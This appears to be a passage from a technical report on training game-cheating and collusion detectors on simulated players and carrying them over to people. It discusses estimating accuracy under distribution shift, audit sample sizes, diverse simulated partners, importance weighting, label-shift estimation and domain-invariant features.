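*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods on 29 data sets with 1,444 trained models. It measured how well each method ranked the models by accuracy, not how far off its estimates were. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and a negative one means that less accurate models tended to get higher estimates.

| Test data | Difference of confidences | Confidence threshold | Agreement on the line |
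|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with artificial blur, noise and so on | .88 | .95 | .99 |
| Product reviews by different people | −.23 | .75 | .81 |
| Tissue samples from different hospitals | −.51 | .30 | −.64 |
| Photographs of blond men | .37 | .39 | .16 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women | −.75 | .05 | −.53 |

The methods did best on artificial distortions, which earlier studies had mostly used to test them. They did worst when the classifier had learned a shortcut. In the training data for the photographs, most blond people were women and most men had dark hair, so classifiers were confident that blond men weren't blond. When Yu and colleagues tested subgroups of another data set without such a strong shortcut, the threshold method's correlation was at least .74 in every subgroup. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) also found that the threshold and difference-of-confidences methods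 are sensitive to differences between the data used to fit them and the test data.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) tested the methods on 197 shifts in images. Estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 4.4 points with a threshold, 7.3 with average confidence after temperature scaling, and 10.4 with the difference of confidences. Fitting a separate correction for each predicted class reduced all three errors.

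Precision was much harder to estimate. The methods were off by 31 points on average, or 27 with separate corrections. Changes in class proportions also caused large errors. When the test images came only from the two classes that were rarest in training, estimates of accuracy were off by 27 points, or 22 with separate corrections. Both problems would affect a cheating detector, because a game company needs to know how many accusations are right, and cheating is usually much rarer among people than in the simulation.

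Some methods assume that the class proportions stay the same. Confidence optimal transport, one of the ten in ODP-Bench, estimates error by comparing the predictions on new data with the true class proportions in the source data. If half of the simulated players cheat but only 2% of people do, the method would estimate that a perfect detector is wrong about 48% of people. A method with a similar reference point did well on radar signals, with most of its errors below 10 points (*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, 2026). None of these tests involved simulated players.

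### Why no method can work in general

Suppose a collusion detector flags any player who spares an opponent, and 30.6% of the people in a game do so. In one population, all of these players collude and nobody else does. In another, they are all honest and everybody else colludes. The unlabelled matches are identical, but the detector is right about everyone in the first population and wrong about everyone in the second. Any method that uses only simulated data and unlabelled human matches must give the same accuracy estimate for both, so it will be off by at least 50 percentage points for one of them. More matches or features wouldn't help, because two populations with identical inputs could still have opposite labels.

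The problem extends beyond these extreme populations. Garg and colleagues proved that one can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift allow just one relation between behaviour and label, P(y|x). Assuming either covariate shift or label shift is enough, but the two assumptions lead to different accuracy estimates.

For example, suppose that people spare opponents 20% of the time, compared with 42.5% in the simulation. Under covariate shift, sparing an opponent is as strong a sign of collusion as it is in the simulation, so the detector is 85% accurate and 6% of its accusations are wrong. Under label shift, colluders and non-colluders each behave as they do in the simulation, but only 20% of people collude, so the detector is 92% accurate and 20% of its accusations are wrong. Both explanations fit the unlabelled matches perfectly.

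*Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the type of shift is generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods for estimating performance commonly assume that P(y|x) hasn't changed. With simulated players, this assumption is often the most doubtful one, so researchers would have to justify it using what they know about the game.

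### What a shift alarm proves

A shift alarm is a statistical test that compares new matches with the training data, for example by using a source classifier. If it goes off, the inputs have probably changed, but accuracy may not have fallen. Accuracy can also fall without setting off the alarm.

Both mistakes occur in the collusion example. If people behave like the simulated players but only 2% collude, the share who spare an opponent drops from 42.5% to 6.5%. Any reasonable test would detect that drop, yet accuracy rises from 87.5% to 94.7%. If half of the people collude, but colluders and non-colluders both behave differently from their simulated counterparts, the share is 45%. Accuracy then falls to 65%, but a test comparing 1,000 simulated and 1,000 human matches would miss the change in the share about four times out of five.

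Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A company that tested every day at the 5% significance level would get about 18 a year even if nothing changed.

An alarm for distribution shift is expected when a classifier trained on simulated players is first used on people, so it adds little information. Alarms are more useful later, for comparing current players with those in the last labelled sample. A difference between the two groups would be a good reason to collect new labels.

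### How many labels an audit needs

In a labelled audit, researchers draw a random sample of human matches, find out the correct labels and count how often the classifier is right. To estimate a share p to within a margin e with 95% confidence, they need about

n = 1.96² p(1 − p)/e²

independent decisions. The worst case is p = 0.5, which gives 385 decisions for a margin of 5 percentage points. If accuracy is around 90%, 139 decisions are enough. Halving the margin takes four times as many. With only 20 games, as in the human test of the Avalon detectors, the worst-case margin is about 22 points.

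Decisions by the same player usually aren't independent, because a classifier that misjudges someone once will often do so again. Statisticians account for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of decisions per player and ρ is the correlation between the classifier's successes on two decisions by the same player. With 20 decisions per player and a correlation of .1, the design effect is 2.9. The audit then needs 2.9 times as many decisions, about 1,120 from 56 players. An audit that stopped at 380 decisions from 19 players would have a margin of nearly 9 points instead of 5.

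| Decisions per player | Design effect | Decisions needed | Players needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 385 | 385 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 540 | 108 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 1,120 | 56 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 4,200 | 42 |

Collecting more decisions from each player soon stops helping. At this correlation, researchers would need at least 39 players even with unlimited decisions from each. The correlation differs between games and classifiers, so researchers should estimate it from a small pilot study.

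### When the behaviour is rare

If 2% of players collude, a random sample of 385 players contains about eight colluders. The sample is large enough to estimate accuracy, but eight colluders are too few to estimate recall. If the detector caught six of them, its recall could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 97%.

Stratified sampling takes more labels from the players likely to matter. Researchers divide the players into groups, sample each group at a different rate and weight each labelled player by the number of players they represent. Suppose the collusion detector has flagged 650 of 10,000 players, 160 of them correctly, and has missed 40 colluders. An audit could label 200 flagged players and 200 others. It would find about 49 colluders among the flagged players, enough to estimate precision to within about 6 percentage points.

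Recall is still uncertain because each unflagged player in the sample represents about 47 others. If the audit finds one colluder among the sampled unflagged players, the estimated recall is 77%, close to the true 80%. If it finds none, the estimate is 100%, and if it finds two, 63%. Researchers can get a more precise estimate by also sampling heavily from players just below the detector's threshold or those whom other players have reported. They must still sample some players from every other group, because otherwise they will miss colluders who score well below the threshold and haven't been reported.

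Labels also have to be very accurate when the behaviour is rare. If expert reviewers mislabel 5% of honest players and 5% of colluders, a random sample will contain more than twice as many honest players labelled as colluders as correctly labelled colluders.

### Base rates in the Game of Hidden Rules

In the Game of Hidden Rules, players move nine pieces from a board into four buckets. A hidden rule, such as a different bucket for each colour, determines which moves are allowed, and players learn only whether each move was accepted. In *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules*, Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a classifier could tell which people had received help in two-player games.

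The help came from a "pseudo-bot", a program that suggested moves and imitated a learner by improving over time. The chance that a suggestion was wrong halved every 4, 8, 12 or 16 suggestions, depending on the condition. The classifier uses only the sequence of accepted and rejected moves. For assisted and unassisted players separately, it estimates how likely each outcome is, given the previous outcome and the player's success rate so far. It then chooses the group in which the whole sequence is more probable.

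The table shows the results on test data. The last two columns follow from the study's counts of right and wrong answers.

| Suggestions until errors halve | Assisted sequences | Accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing "assisted" | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 of 31 | 93.5% | 90.3% | 81.5% |
| 8 | 40 of 51 | 78.4% | 78.4% | 69.8% |
| 12 | 32 of 54 | 59.3% | 59.3% | 59.9% |
| 16 | 33 of 58 | 65.5% | 56.9% | 66.3% |

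In two of the four conditions, the classifier was exactly as accurate as always guessing "assisted". The 93.5% accuracy in another condition is only one sequence better than guessing, and that condition had just three unassisted sequences. Mathew and colleagues say the classifier beat chance in every condition. The balanced accuracy of 69.8% supports this for the condition where errors halved every 8 suggestions, but the 59.9% for 12 suggestions could easily be luck.

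The study shows why an audit should report the class proportions. In the 8-suggestion condition, the classifier flagged 85% of the assisted sequences and 45% of the unassisted ones. If only 2% of players had help, fewer than 4% of its flags would be correct. People made the moves in both the training and the test data, so the study doesn't measure transfer from simulated players.

### Combining a few labels with many unlabelled matches

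Unlabelled matches can make an audit more precise. Suppose a detector's average confidence is 86% on 100,000 human matches. Researchers label a random sample of 400, on which its average confidence is 85% but its accuracy is 71%. Its confidence is 14 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate of its accuracy on all the matches is 72%. This approach, called prediction-powered inference, doesn't assume that the detector is calibrated, because researchers measure the error in its confidence on the labelled sample. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends it to recall, the false-alarm rate and AUROC, including cases where the labelled and unlabelled data differ by covariate shift.

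The gain from using the detector's confidence depends on whether the detector is right more often when it is more confident. When 2% of people collude, and colluders and non-colluders both behave differently from the simulated players, the collusion detector is most confident about the players it flags, and it is wrong about 96% of them. Simply adding its confidence to the audit would then make the estimate less precise than one based on the labels alone.

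## Which changes to the simulated players narrow the gap?

A program trained on simulated players works better with people when those players differ in skill and strategy. It works better still when researchers use a little human data to decide which kinds of player to simulate. Most of the evidence is indirect because it comes from agents that cooperate with people in games, not from classifiers, and hardly any of the studies measure a transfer gap.

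Agents and classifiers both do badly in situations missing from their training, but unrealistic simulated players harm them in different ways. An agent that learns to work with a partner unlike any person only wastes some training. A classifier learns from every example what a behaviour implies about the label, so unrealistic players can teach it something false about people.

### Random variation in skill, goals and errors

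The simplest change is to draw each simulated player's settings at random. In the collusion example, every honest agent spared an opponent 5% of the time and every colluder 80%. Suppose the designers instead draw each honest agent's rate from between 0% and 60% and each colluder's from between 40% and 100%, so that the averages are 30% and 70%. If half the players collude, sparing an opponent now implies a 70% chance of collusion in the simulation, down from 94%. The true figure among people was 67%. The detector still flags the same players, so its accuracy doesn't change, but its confidence is now about right. If a detector uses many features, relying less on this one could also change which players it flags.

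The hotel game provides direct evidence about classifiers. In the 2023 study by Shapira and colleagues, each simulated traveller had its own rule for how many past rounds to check before trusting an agent. They also misjudged reviews by a random amount and improved unevenly, sometimes getting worse for a round. The improvement on hard decisions described earlier held for every agent in the test. But ten simulated travellers per person helped less than four did, possibly because too much simulated data outweighs the human data.

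### Training against a varied population

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained agents for a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, and both earn a reward whenever either delivers a soup. An agent that practised only with copies of itself learns conventions that new partners don't share.

The Fictitious Co-Play method first trains 32 agents by self-play from different random starting points, so that they develop different habits, such as which way to step when two cooks meet. It saves a version of each agent before training, when the agent reaches half its final score, and at the end of training. A new agent then trains with the 96 saved versions as partners. The saved versions no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

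The new agent did much better when it trained with less skilled versions of its partners as well as the finished ones. It delivered 10.6 soups per game with a program that imitated human players, but only 4.7 if it had trained with the finished versions alone. With an untrained partner, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. When the less skilled versions were left out, varying the partners' network size and memory made up for only part of the loss. In games with 114 people, the agent again did better if its training had included the less skilled versions. It also did better than an agent that had trained with an imitator of human players.

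Training with the untrained versions may have helped because the agent learned to keep working when its partner did nothing useful. The people in the study rarely moved, which fully trained agents seldom encounter in a partner. Untrained networks still don't cook like human beginners, just as weakened chess engines don't make the mistakes of weak players.

A cheating detector could similarly learn from half-trained honest players that clumsy play isn't suspicious. The designers would have to vary the cheaters' skill as well. If all the cheaters were fully trained and many of the honest players weren't, the detector could learn to treat skilled play as a sign of cheating.

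*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that practice with varied, imperfect partners helped an agent cooperate with 40 people. Scores were still generally lower with people than between AI agents, which the researchers attribute to differences in the participants' experience with Overcooked.

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners during training. In games with 73 people, their agent scored higher than agents trained by five other methods, although it had never trained in the two test kitchens and four of the other agents had. A simulator for Avalon could similarly vary the number of players and the special roles, which Saad and colleagues kept the same in all their generated games.

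In a small test in the same study, Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell from the agent's internal activity whether its simulated partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training. They then applied these classifiers to games with people. The people classified as "late" reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, but predicted stage and reported experience matched only loosely. Because experience isn't the same as skill, the test doesn't measure the classifiers' accuracy on people, but it suggests that some information about skill carries over from simulated players to people.

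### Generating players from a learned space of styles

A population contains a limited number of players. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, describe GAMMA, a method that learns from recorded games how to generate new ones. It uses a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder reads a game record τ and summarises the player's style as a short list of numbers, z. The decoder predicts the player's next action from z and the game so far. Training maximises

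E[Σ log p(aₜ | z, game so far)] − β KL(q(z|τ) ‖ N(0, I)).

The first term rewards accurate predictions of each action aₜ. The second keeps q, the encoder's distribution over styles, close to a standard normal distribution, and β sets how strongly. Researchers can then draw z from the normal distribution to generate a plausible new player, often with a style between those in the data. The agent practises with a different generated partner in every game.

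Liang and colleagues tested the agents with 80 people in two kitchens. In the harder one, players could make onion soup or tomato soup, and a wrong ingredient could ruin the dish. Two of the simulated populations came from MEP and CoMeDi, which are newer methods than Fictitious Co-Play. MEP rewards variety in a population's actions, and CoMeDi looks for partners that cooperate badly with one another, on the theory that they must have different conventions.

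| The agent's training partners | Team score with people, one soup | Team score with people, two soups |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play population | 26 | 34 |
| Generator trained on that population | 58 | 65 |
| CoMeDi population | 57 | 27 |
| Generator trained on that population | 72 | 35 |
| MEP population | 76 | 64 |
| Generator trained on that population | 81 | 88 |
| Imitator of human players | 54 | 85 |
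| Generator trained on human games | 60 | 78 |
| Generator trained on the MEP population and adjusted to human games | 91 | 93 |

Using a generator raised the score in seven of eight comparisons, although the gain from 76 to 81 could easily be chance. The scores may understate the differences between agents, because people can make up for a weak partner by doing more of the work.

The method can fail when the original population lacks a strategy, as the CoMeDi population did. CoMeDi's safeguard against partners who sabotage each other discourages having both onion cooks and tomato cooks in one population, because the two can get the game stuck when they share a pot. None of its partners made tomato soup, so the generator trained on them never did either, and agents trained with either the population or the generator did badly with people. Liang and colleagues summarise the problem as "garbage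 in, garbage out". A generator of simulated cheaters would have the same weakness. If the original cheaters never used a certain trick, generating more of them wouldn't teach a detector to recognise it.

The imitator of human players beat the Fictitious Co-Play population in both kitchens, the reverse of the 2021 result. The 2021 imitator learned from only half the data from five human sessions per kitchen, and Liang and colleagues' version of Fictitious Co-Play started from eight self-play agents instead of 32. So the 2021 study doesn't show that varied simulated players are better than human data in general.

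The best results came from combining the partner generator with human data. Liang and colleagues ran a few dozen human games through the encoder, averaged the resulting styles, and drew new partners from around that average instead of around zero. They also retrained part of the generator on the human games. Compared with the same generator without human data, the score rose from 81 to 91 in one kitchen and from 88 to 93 in the other, though the second gain is small enough that it could be due to chance.

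However, retraining on too little human data can do harm. In an early experiment with only 11 human games for the two-soup kitchen, retraining the whole generator led to a score of 34, while retraining only the decoder led to 104. The researchers think the fully retrained generator had overfitted, learning the peculiarities of those few games. Penalising large changes to the generator mostly solved the problem.

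*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes a later agent that also uses a learned space of partner strategies. The agent scored higher than GAMMA in a study with 119 people.

Moving the simulated players towards the average person would be riskier for a cheating detector. Most people are honest, so the average human style is roughly the honest one, and simulated cheaters sampled near it would behave too much like honest players. To avoid this, researchers would need at least a few known human cheaters to find a separate average for them.

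### Choosing prompts that fit human choices

Researchers can fit the prompts for language-model players to human data. Manning and Horton (2026) did this in *General Social Agents* for the 11–20 game, in which a player earns a bonus by asking for exactly one less than the other player. Without special instructions, GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87% of trials, while people most often asked for 17 or 18.

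The researchers wrote ten prompts, most of them based on a theory about how many steps ahead people think. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, one who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. They then searched for the mixture of prompts that came closest to the human choices:

minimise d(P, Σ wᵢP̂ᵢ), with wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ wᵢ = 1,

where P is the distribution of human choices, P̂ᵢ is the distribution that prompt i produces, wᵢ is the share of players who receive that prompt, and d is a measure of distance. In the best mixture, 47% of the players varied between one and three steps of reasoning and 34% between zero and five. Most of the others picked low numbers at random or took the largest guaranteed amount.

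Manning and Horton fitted the mixture only to the choices of 108 people in the original game, then tested it on two variants with different payoffs. The table shows the forward KL divergence from human choices, where lower is better.

| Game | GPT-4o without special instructions | Fitted mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Original, used for fitting | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Variant in which asking for less costs little | 0.93 | 0.15 |
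| Variant with a bonus for choosing 20 against 11 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

They then made up four new games and tested them on 955 people. The mixture's divergence from the human choices was 53–73% lower than that of GPT-4o without special instructions. In two of these games, the mixture predicted people's choices better than the human choices from the corresponding older games did.

Simulated players can fit one game closely and still predict variants of it poorly. The researchers also wrote prompts such as "You always pick 17", one for each number. With the right weights, these matched the original human choices perfectly, but they did worse than GPT-4o without instructions on both variants. Testing them on held-out people from the original game wouldn't have revealed this, because these simulated players make the same choices in every game. Someone fitting simulated players for a detector should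 therefore test them on a different map or set of rules, not just on new matches.

In the largest test, Manning and Horton defined 883,320 games by varying the payoffs and rules, drew 1,500 at random, and collected choices from about 4,200 people. On average, the mixture assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as GPT-4o without instructions did, but only 1.22 times as much as a uniform guess. GPT-4o without instructions therefore did worse than uniform guessing, and much of the improvement came from correcting its excessive confidence in a few choices.

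The study didn't train a classifier on the simulated choices, and it measured only single choices. A mixture can match these without reproducing how any one person responds to earlier rounds, and those responses mattered a lot in the hotel game.

### Alternating between simulation and play with people

Researchers who want to simulate how people respond to a program need records of people using it, but they can't collect useful ones until the program works reasonably well. Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues (2022), in *i-Sim2Real*, solved this problem for a robot arm that plays table tennis. The aim was to keep a rally going with a person for as long as possible. The procedure was as follows:

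1. Record a person hitting balls across the table while the robot does nothing.
2. Build a simple model of that person's shots and train the robot on it in simulation.
3. Let the robot practise with the person and record the new shots.
4. Refit the model to all the shots so far, return to simulation, and repeat.

After three rounds, the robot managed rallies of 22 hits on average and 150 at best. Abeyruwan and colleagues compared it with a robot that had practised just as much with people but had trained in simulation only once, on the first model. Rallies with the robot trained over three rounds were about 70% longer for beginners and 175% longer for intermediate players. That robot also kept about 70% of its performance with people it hadn't trained with, compared with about 30% for the other robot.

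Most of the benefit seems to have come from the better model of the person. When the researchers trained another robot on a refined model from the start, it did about as well with beginners and intermediate players after 35% as much practice with people.

But rallies got noticeably shorter after each return to simulation, before the robot practised with the person again. One likely reason is the human model, which consists of 16 numbers, the smallest and largest values for where a ball starts, how fast it moves and where it lands. The simulator draws each shot at random from these ranges, without spin and independently of the previous shot. Errors in the simulated physics or sensors could also have contributed.

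The one advanced player had longer rallies with the robot that hadn't returned to simulation. Abeyruwan and colleagues couldn't fully explain this, but suggest that the other robot played fast topspin shots, which the player returned even faster. The study had five players, four of whom co-wrote the paper, so we can't tell how common such exceptions are. The players didn't know which robot they were evaluating, which makes bias less likely.

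The same cycle would suit a cheating detector, because people change how they play once a game starts using one. After each round, the company could refit its simulated players to recent matches and retrain the detector. Unlike the shots, however, these matches would need labels showing which players had cheated. If the company took those labels from the detector, the cheaters it had missed would be labelled honest, and the next simulation would train the detector to miss them again. The company would therefore need some labels from another source, such as the random audits described earlier.

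### Variety or realism?

A variety of simulated players can help even when none of them is realistic. An untrained simulated cook doesn't resemble any real person, and a simulated traveller who chooses at random resembles people very little, but removing either from the training data made the results worse. Mehri and colleagues also found that mixing two language models made their simulated users slightly more like real ones than using either model alone.

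More varied partners don't always produce a better agent, though. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the partners within each of four populations acted in the same situation. CoMeDi's partners varied the most on average. In both kitchens where people played, Zhang and colleagues' own partners varied the least, yet the agent trained with them did best. That agent had other advantages, including practice in many kitchens, so the result doesn't show that variety is harmful. But a population can score high on such a measure and still lack something people do, such as making tomato soup.

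Researchers are now trying to choose more deliberately how simulated players differ. *PopGen* (2026) describes a method that writes out different ways of playing in words and then turns them into agents. Training with these agents improved cooperation with the most difficult new partners, but all the partners in the test were simulated. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) instead varies the partners' perception and movement within human limits. The resulting partners behave roughly like real players but vary less, and the researchers have not yet tested with people whether training with these partners helps.

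Too much variety among simulated players can hide a real clue from a classifier. Suppose the designers of the collusion simulation know nothing about how people play and let every player's sparing rate range from 0% to 100%, whether or not the player colludes. Colluders and honest players then both spare opponents half the time on average, so the detector learns to ignore sparing, even though human colluders spared opponents twice as often as honest people did.

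A small amount of human data would help the designers choose better ranges. With matches by 100 players known to be honest, they could estimate the average honest sparing rate of 30% to within about nine percentage points. When colluders are rare, this is the most useful rate to estimate accurately, because honest players then account for most of the detector's accusations.

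## Which changes to training and calibration narrow the gap?

Unlabelled human matches are enough to correct a classifier if people differ from simulated players only in which situations they get into (covariate shift) or in how often they cheat (label shift). If the same behaviour means something different among people (conditional shift), the correction needs labelled human matches. Pretraining on simulated data can reduce the number of labelled matches needed, and even a few of them can make the classifier's probabilities much more realistic.

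### Weighting the simulated matches

Importance weighting makes a simulated match count for more in training if matches like it are more common among people. Each match gets a weight

w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x),

and training minimises the weighted average loss, (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Suppose simulated players are mostly aggressive and people are mostly cautious, and a detector makes more mistakes on cautious matches.

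| | Simulated matches | Human matches | Weight | Detector's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 90% | 30% | 1/3 | 5% |
| Cautious | 10% | 70% | 7 | 25% |

The detector's overall error is 7% on simulated matches and 19% on human ones. Weighting aggressive matches in the simulated test set by 1/3 and cautious ones by 7 gives the 19% without any human labels, because 0.9 × 1/3 × 5% + 0.1 × 7 × 25% = 19%. Using the same weights in training favors accuracy on cautious matches, if necessary at the expense of accuracy on aggressive ones.

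Researchers can compute the weights using a source classifier trained on equal numbers of simulated and human matches. If the classifier gives a match probability s of being human, the match's weight is s/(1 − s). Here cautious matches would have a probability of 87.5%, so their weight would be 0.875/0.125 = 7.

The price is a loss of information. The effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²,

is roughly the number of unweighted matches that would give an equally precise estimate. With 1,000 simulated matches, it is 1,000²/5,000 = 200, because 100 cautious matches carry 70% of the total weight. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, describe small effective samples as the usual explanation when importance weighting fails. Researchers who control the simulator have a better option, which is to generate 700 cautious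 matches and 300 aggressive ones.

Weighting can't help with behaviour that never occurs in the simulation, because there are no simulated examples to weight. Researchers can only calculate a range for the overall error. If 20% of human matches contain such behaviour and the weighted error on the rest is 10%, the overall error is between 8% and 28%.

### Long matches and irrelevant differences

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* why weighting is especially hard for sequences such as matches. A sequence's weight is the product of the weights of its steps, so small differences multiply. If the steps are independent, the average squared weight grows exponentially with length. If people sometimes make even one move that simulated players never make, some human matches have no simulated counterpart.

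For example, suppose simulated players make an aggressive move half the time and people do so 40% of the time. Reweighting the simulated moves to match people gives each aggressive move a weight of 0.8 and every other move 1.2, so 1,000 simulated moves are as informative as about 960 moves by people. For matches of 100 moves, the weights multiply across moves, and 1,000 simulated matches are only as informative as about 20 matches between people.

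Many differences between simulated and human matches have nothing to do with the label, and weighting for them wastes data. In the comparison of conversations with AI assistants described earlier, 99.8% of simulated users were polite but only 4.7% of people were. If a game showed the same difference, weighting for politeness would give each of the few impolite simulated matches a weight of nearly 500, and 1,000 matches would provide about as much information as two. This loss would be unnecessary if politeness didn't help identify cheaters.

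Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, avoid some of this waste. They use the labelled source data to learn a short summary of the input that keeps what predicts the label, then estimate weights from the summary alone. Across six data sets, this method had the highest average accuracy of the four variants they compared. It still assumes that a given summary implies the same label probabilities in both kinds of data. That assumption could fail here, because a summary learned from simulated players may leave out information that predicts the label only among people.

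Importance weights may also have little effect on large neural networks. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) tested class weight ratios of up to 256 to 1. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but after enough training most of the networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of the experiments and reached consistent conclusions. This is probably because the weights determine which training errors matter most, and a network that fits every training example makes no such errors. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameter values, restored some of the effect, but the result then depends on the strength of the penalty as well as on the weights.

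### Estimating how many people cheat

Under label shift, cheaters and honest people behave just like their simulated counterparts, so a detector flags the same share of each group as it did in the simulation. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use this to estimate the class proportions in unlabelled data. They start from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class, measured on held-out source data. With two classes, the share of people flagged is

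f = πt + (1 − π)a,

where π is the unknown share of cheaters, t is the share of cheaters that the detector flags, and a is the share of honest players that it flags. Solving for π gives

π = (f − a) / (t − a).

The collusion detector flags 80% of simulated colluders and 5% of simulated honest players. If people behave just like the simulated players and 2% of them collude, it flags 6.5% of them, and the formula gives the correct rate of (6.5 − 5)/(80 − 5) = 2%.

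Researchers can then retrain the detector with weights that depend only on the class. Half of the simulated players collude, so the weights are 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 for colluders and 0.98/0.5 = 1.96 for honest players. No weight can exceed 2, and 1,000 weighted players provide about as much information as 520 unweighted ones, far more than in the examples of covariate shift.

The method works with biased and uncalibrated classifiers, and it doesn't get harder as the number of features grows. But the classifier must separate the classes reasonably well, because the formula divides by t − a. With 1,000 people, the collusion detector's estimate has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. If the detector flagged 30% of colluders and 20% of honest players instead, the margin would be about 25 points.

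The more serious problem is that people may not behave like the simulated players. In the version of the example where they don't, the detector flags 30.6% of people, and the formula gives (30.6 − 5)/75, or 34% colluders, when the true share is 2%. Nearly all of the extra flags come from honest people, who spare opponents 30% of the time instead of 5%, but the formula attributes those flags to colluders.

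*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares this approach with a maximum-likelihood method, which estimates the class proportions that best explain the classifier's predicted probabilities. With a single yes-or-no feature, a detector calibrated on the simulation would again give 34%, because both methods rely on the same assumption.

A company with several features could partly check that assumption by making a separate estimate from each. If sparing an opponent implied 34% colluders and another feature implied 2%, at least one of the features must behave differently among people than in simulation, although the company wouldn't know which. Agreement between the estimates would support the assumption but not prove it, since both features could be misleading in the same way.

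A few labels may not be enough to estimate the share of colluders accurately. With matches by 100 people known to be honest, the company could estimate honest players' sparing rate to within 9 percentage points. But human colluders spare opponents only 30 points more often than honest people do, so a 9-point error would change the estimated share of colluders by about 30 points.

### Features that don't reveal the source

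Instead of weighting matches, researchers can train a network to use features that look the same for simulated players and people. The network minimises

classification loss + α × adaptation loss,

where the adaptation loss measures how different the two groups' features are and α sets how much that matters. It needs labels only for the simulated matches.

In the adversarial training that Ganin and colleagues describe, the adaptation loss comes from a source classifier, which learns to tell simulated players from people while the rest of the network learns to produce features that fool it. Covariance matching is simpler. It compares only how much each feature varies and how strongly the features vary together in the two groups. Either method could teach a detector to ignore politeness, for example, if politeness distinguishes simulated players from people but not cheaters from honest players.

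However, hiding the source can increase errors when the classes occur in different proportions. Suppose half of the simulated players cheat and 2% of people do. If the features have the same distribution in both groups, any detector that uses them flags the same share of each group. A detector that is perfect on simulated players flags half of them, so it also flags half of the people and falsely accuses at least 48% of them. Flagging fewer people would mean missing simulated cheaters, so the error rates on simulated players and on people always add up to at least 48%.

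*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* proves a more general limit,

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_classes − d_features)²,

where each d is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence between source and target data, calculated with base-2 logarithms. The limit applies when the class proportions differ at least as much as the features do. In the cheating example it gives only 13%, so it is much weaker than the direct argument, but it also covers features that hide the source imperfectly. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls such methods "fundamentally flawed" when class proportions differ.

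Experiments on recognising handwritten and photographed digits showed a similar pattern when the collections contained the ten digits in different proportions. During adversarial training, accuracy on the target data rose quickly for fewer than ten rounds and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the training data kept rising. Someone without labels for the target data wouldn't have known when to stop training.

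Equal class proportions don't guarantee success either, because the network can match simulated cheaters with honest people. In an example adapted from the same paper, each match has a score. Simulated scores range from −1 to 0, with cheaters above −0.5, and human scores range from 1 to 2, with cheaters below 1.5. A detector that flags everything between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no mistakes on either group. If the network adds 1 to the simulated scores and subtracts 1 from the human ones, both groups range from 0 to 1, and no source classifier can tell them apart. But cheaters now have the high scores in the simulated group and the low scores in the human group, so any rule that classifies every simulated match correctly gets every human match wrong.

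*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that hiding which dataset an example came from may remove information needed to predict its label. It gives examples where the source and target data partly overlap and ordinary training on the source data does better.

For games, the safest version would first match the share of cheaters in the simulated data to the share in the human data, then train the network to hide whether the data came from simulation or people. This requires knowing roughly how many people cheat, and the 34% estimate shows how inaccurate such estimates can be without labels.

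### Do these methods beat ordinary training?

*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) compared adaptation methods with ordinary training. It used artificial data with controlled types of shift, and eight real data sets of images, text, tables and brain signals. None of the data came from games. The table shows accuracy on the artificial data.

| | Covariate shift | Label shift | Conditional shift |
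|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on source data | 88% | 85% | 66% |
| Seven weighting methods | 85–89% | 83–86% | 64–71% |
| Covariance matching | 74% | 70% | 76% |
| Optimal transport | 71% | 60% | 82% |
| Training on labelled target data | 92% | 93% | 82% |

Optimal transport moves the source examples onto the target examples while changing them as little as possible in total. Under conditional shift, it did as well as training on target labels because a simple movement of the data connected source and target, as the method assumes. A strong assumption like this can replace the target labels that conditional shift otherwise requires, but only if it is true. Under label shift, the same method lowered performance by 25 percentage points.

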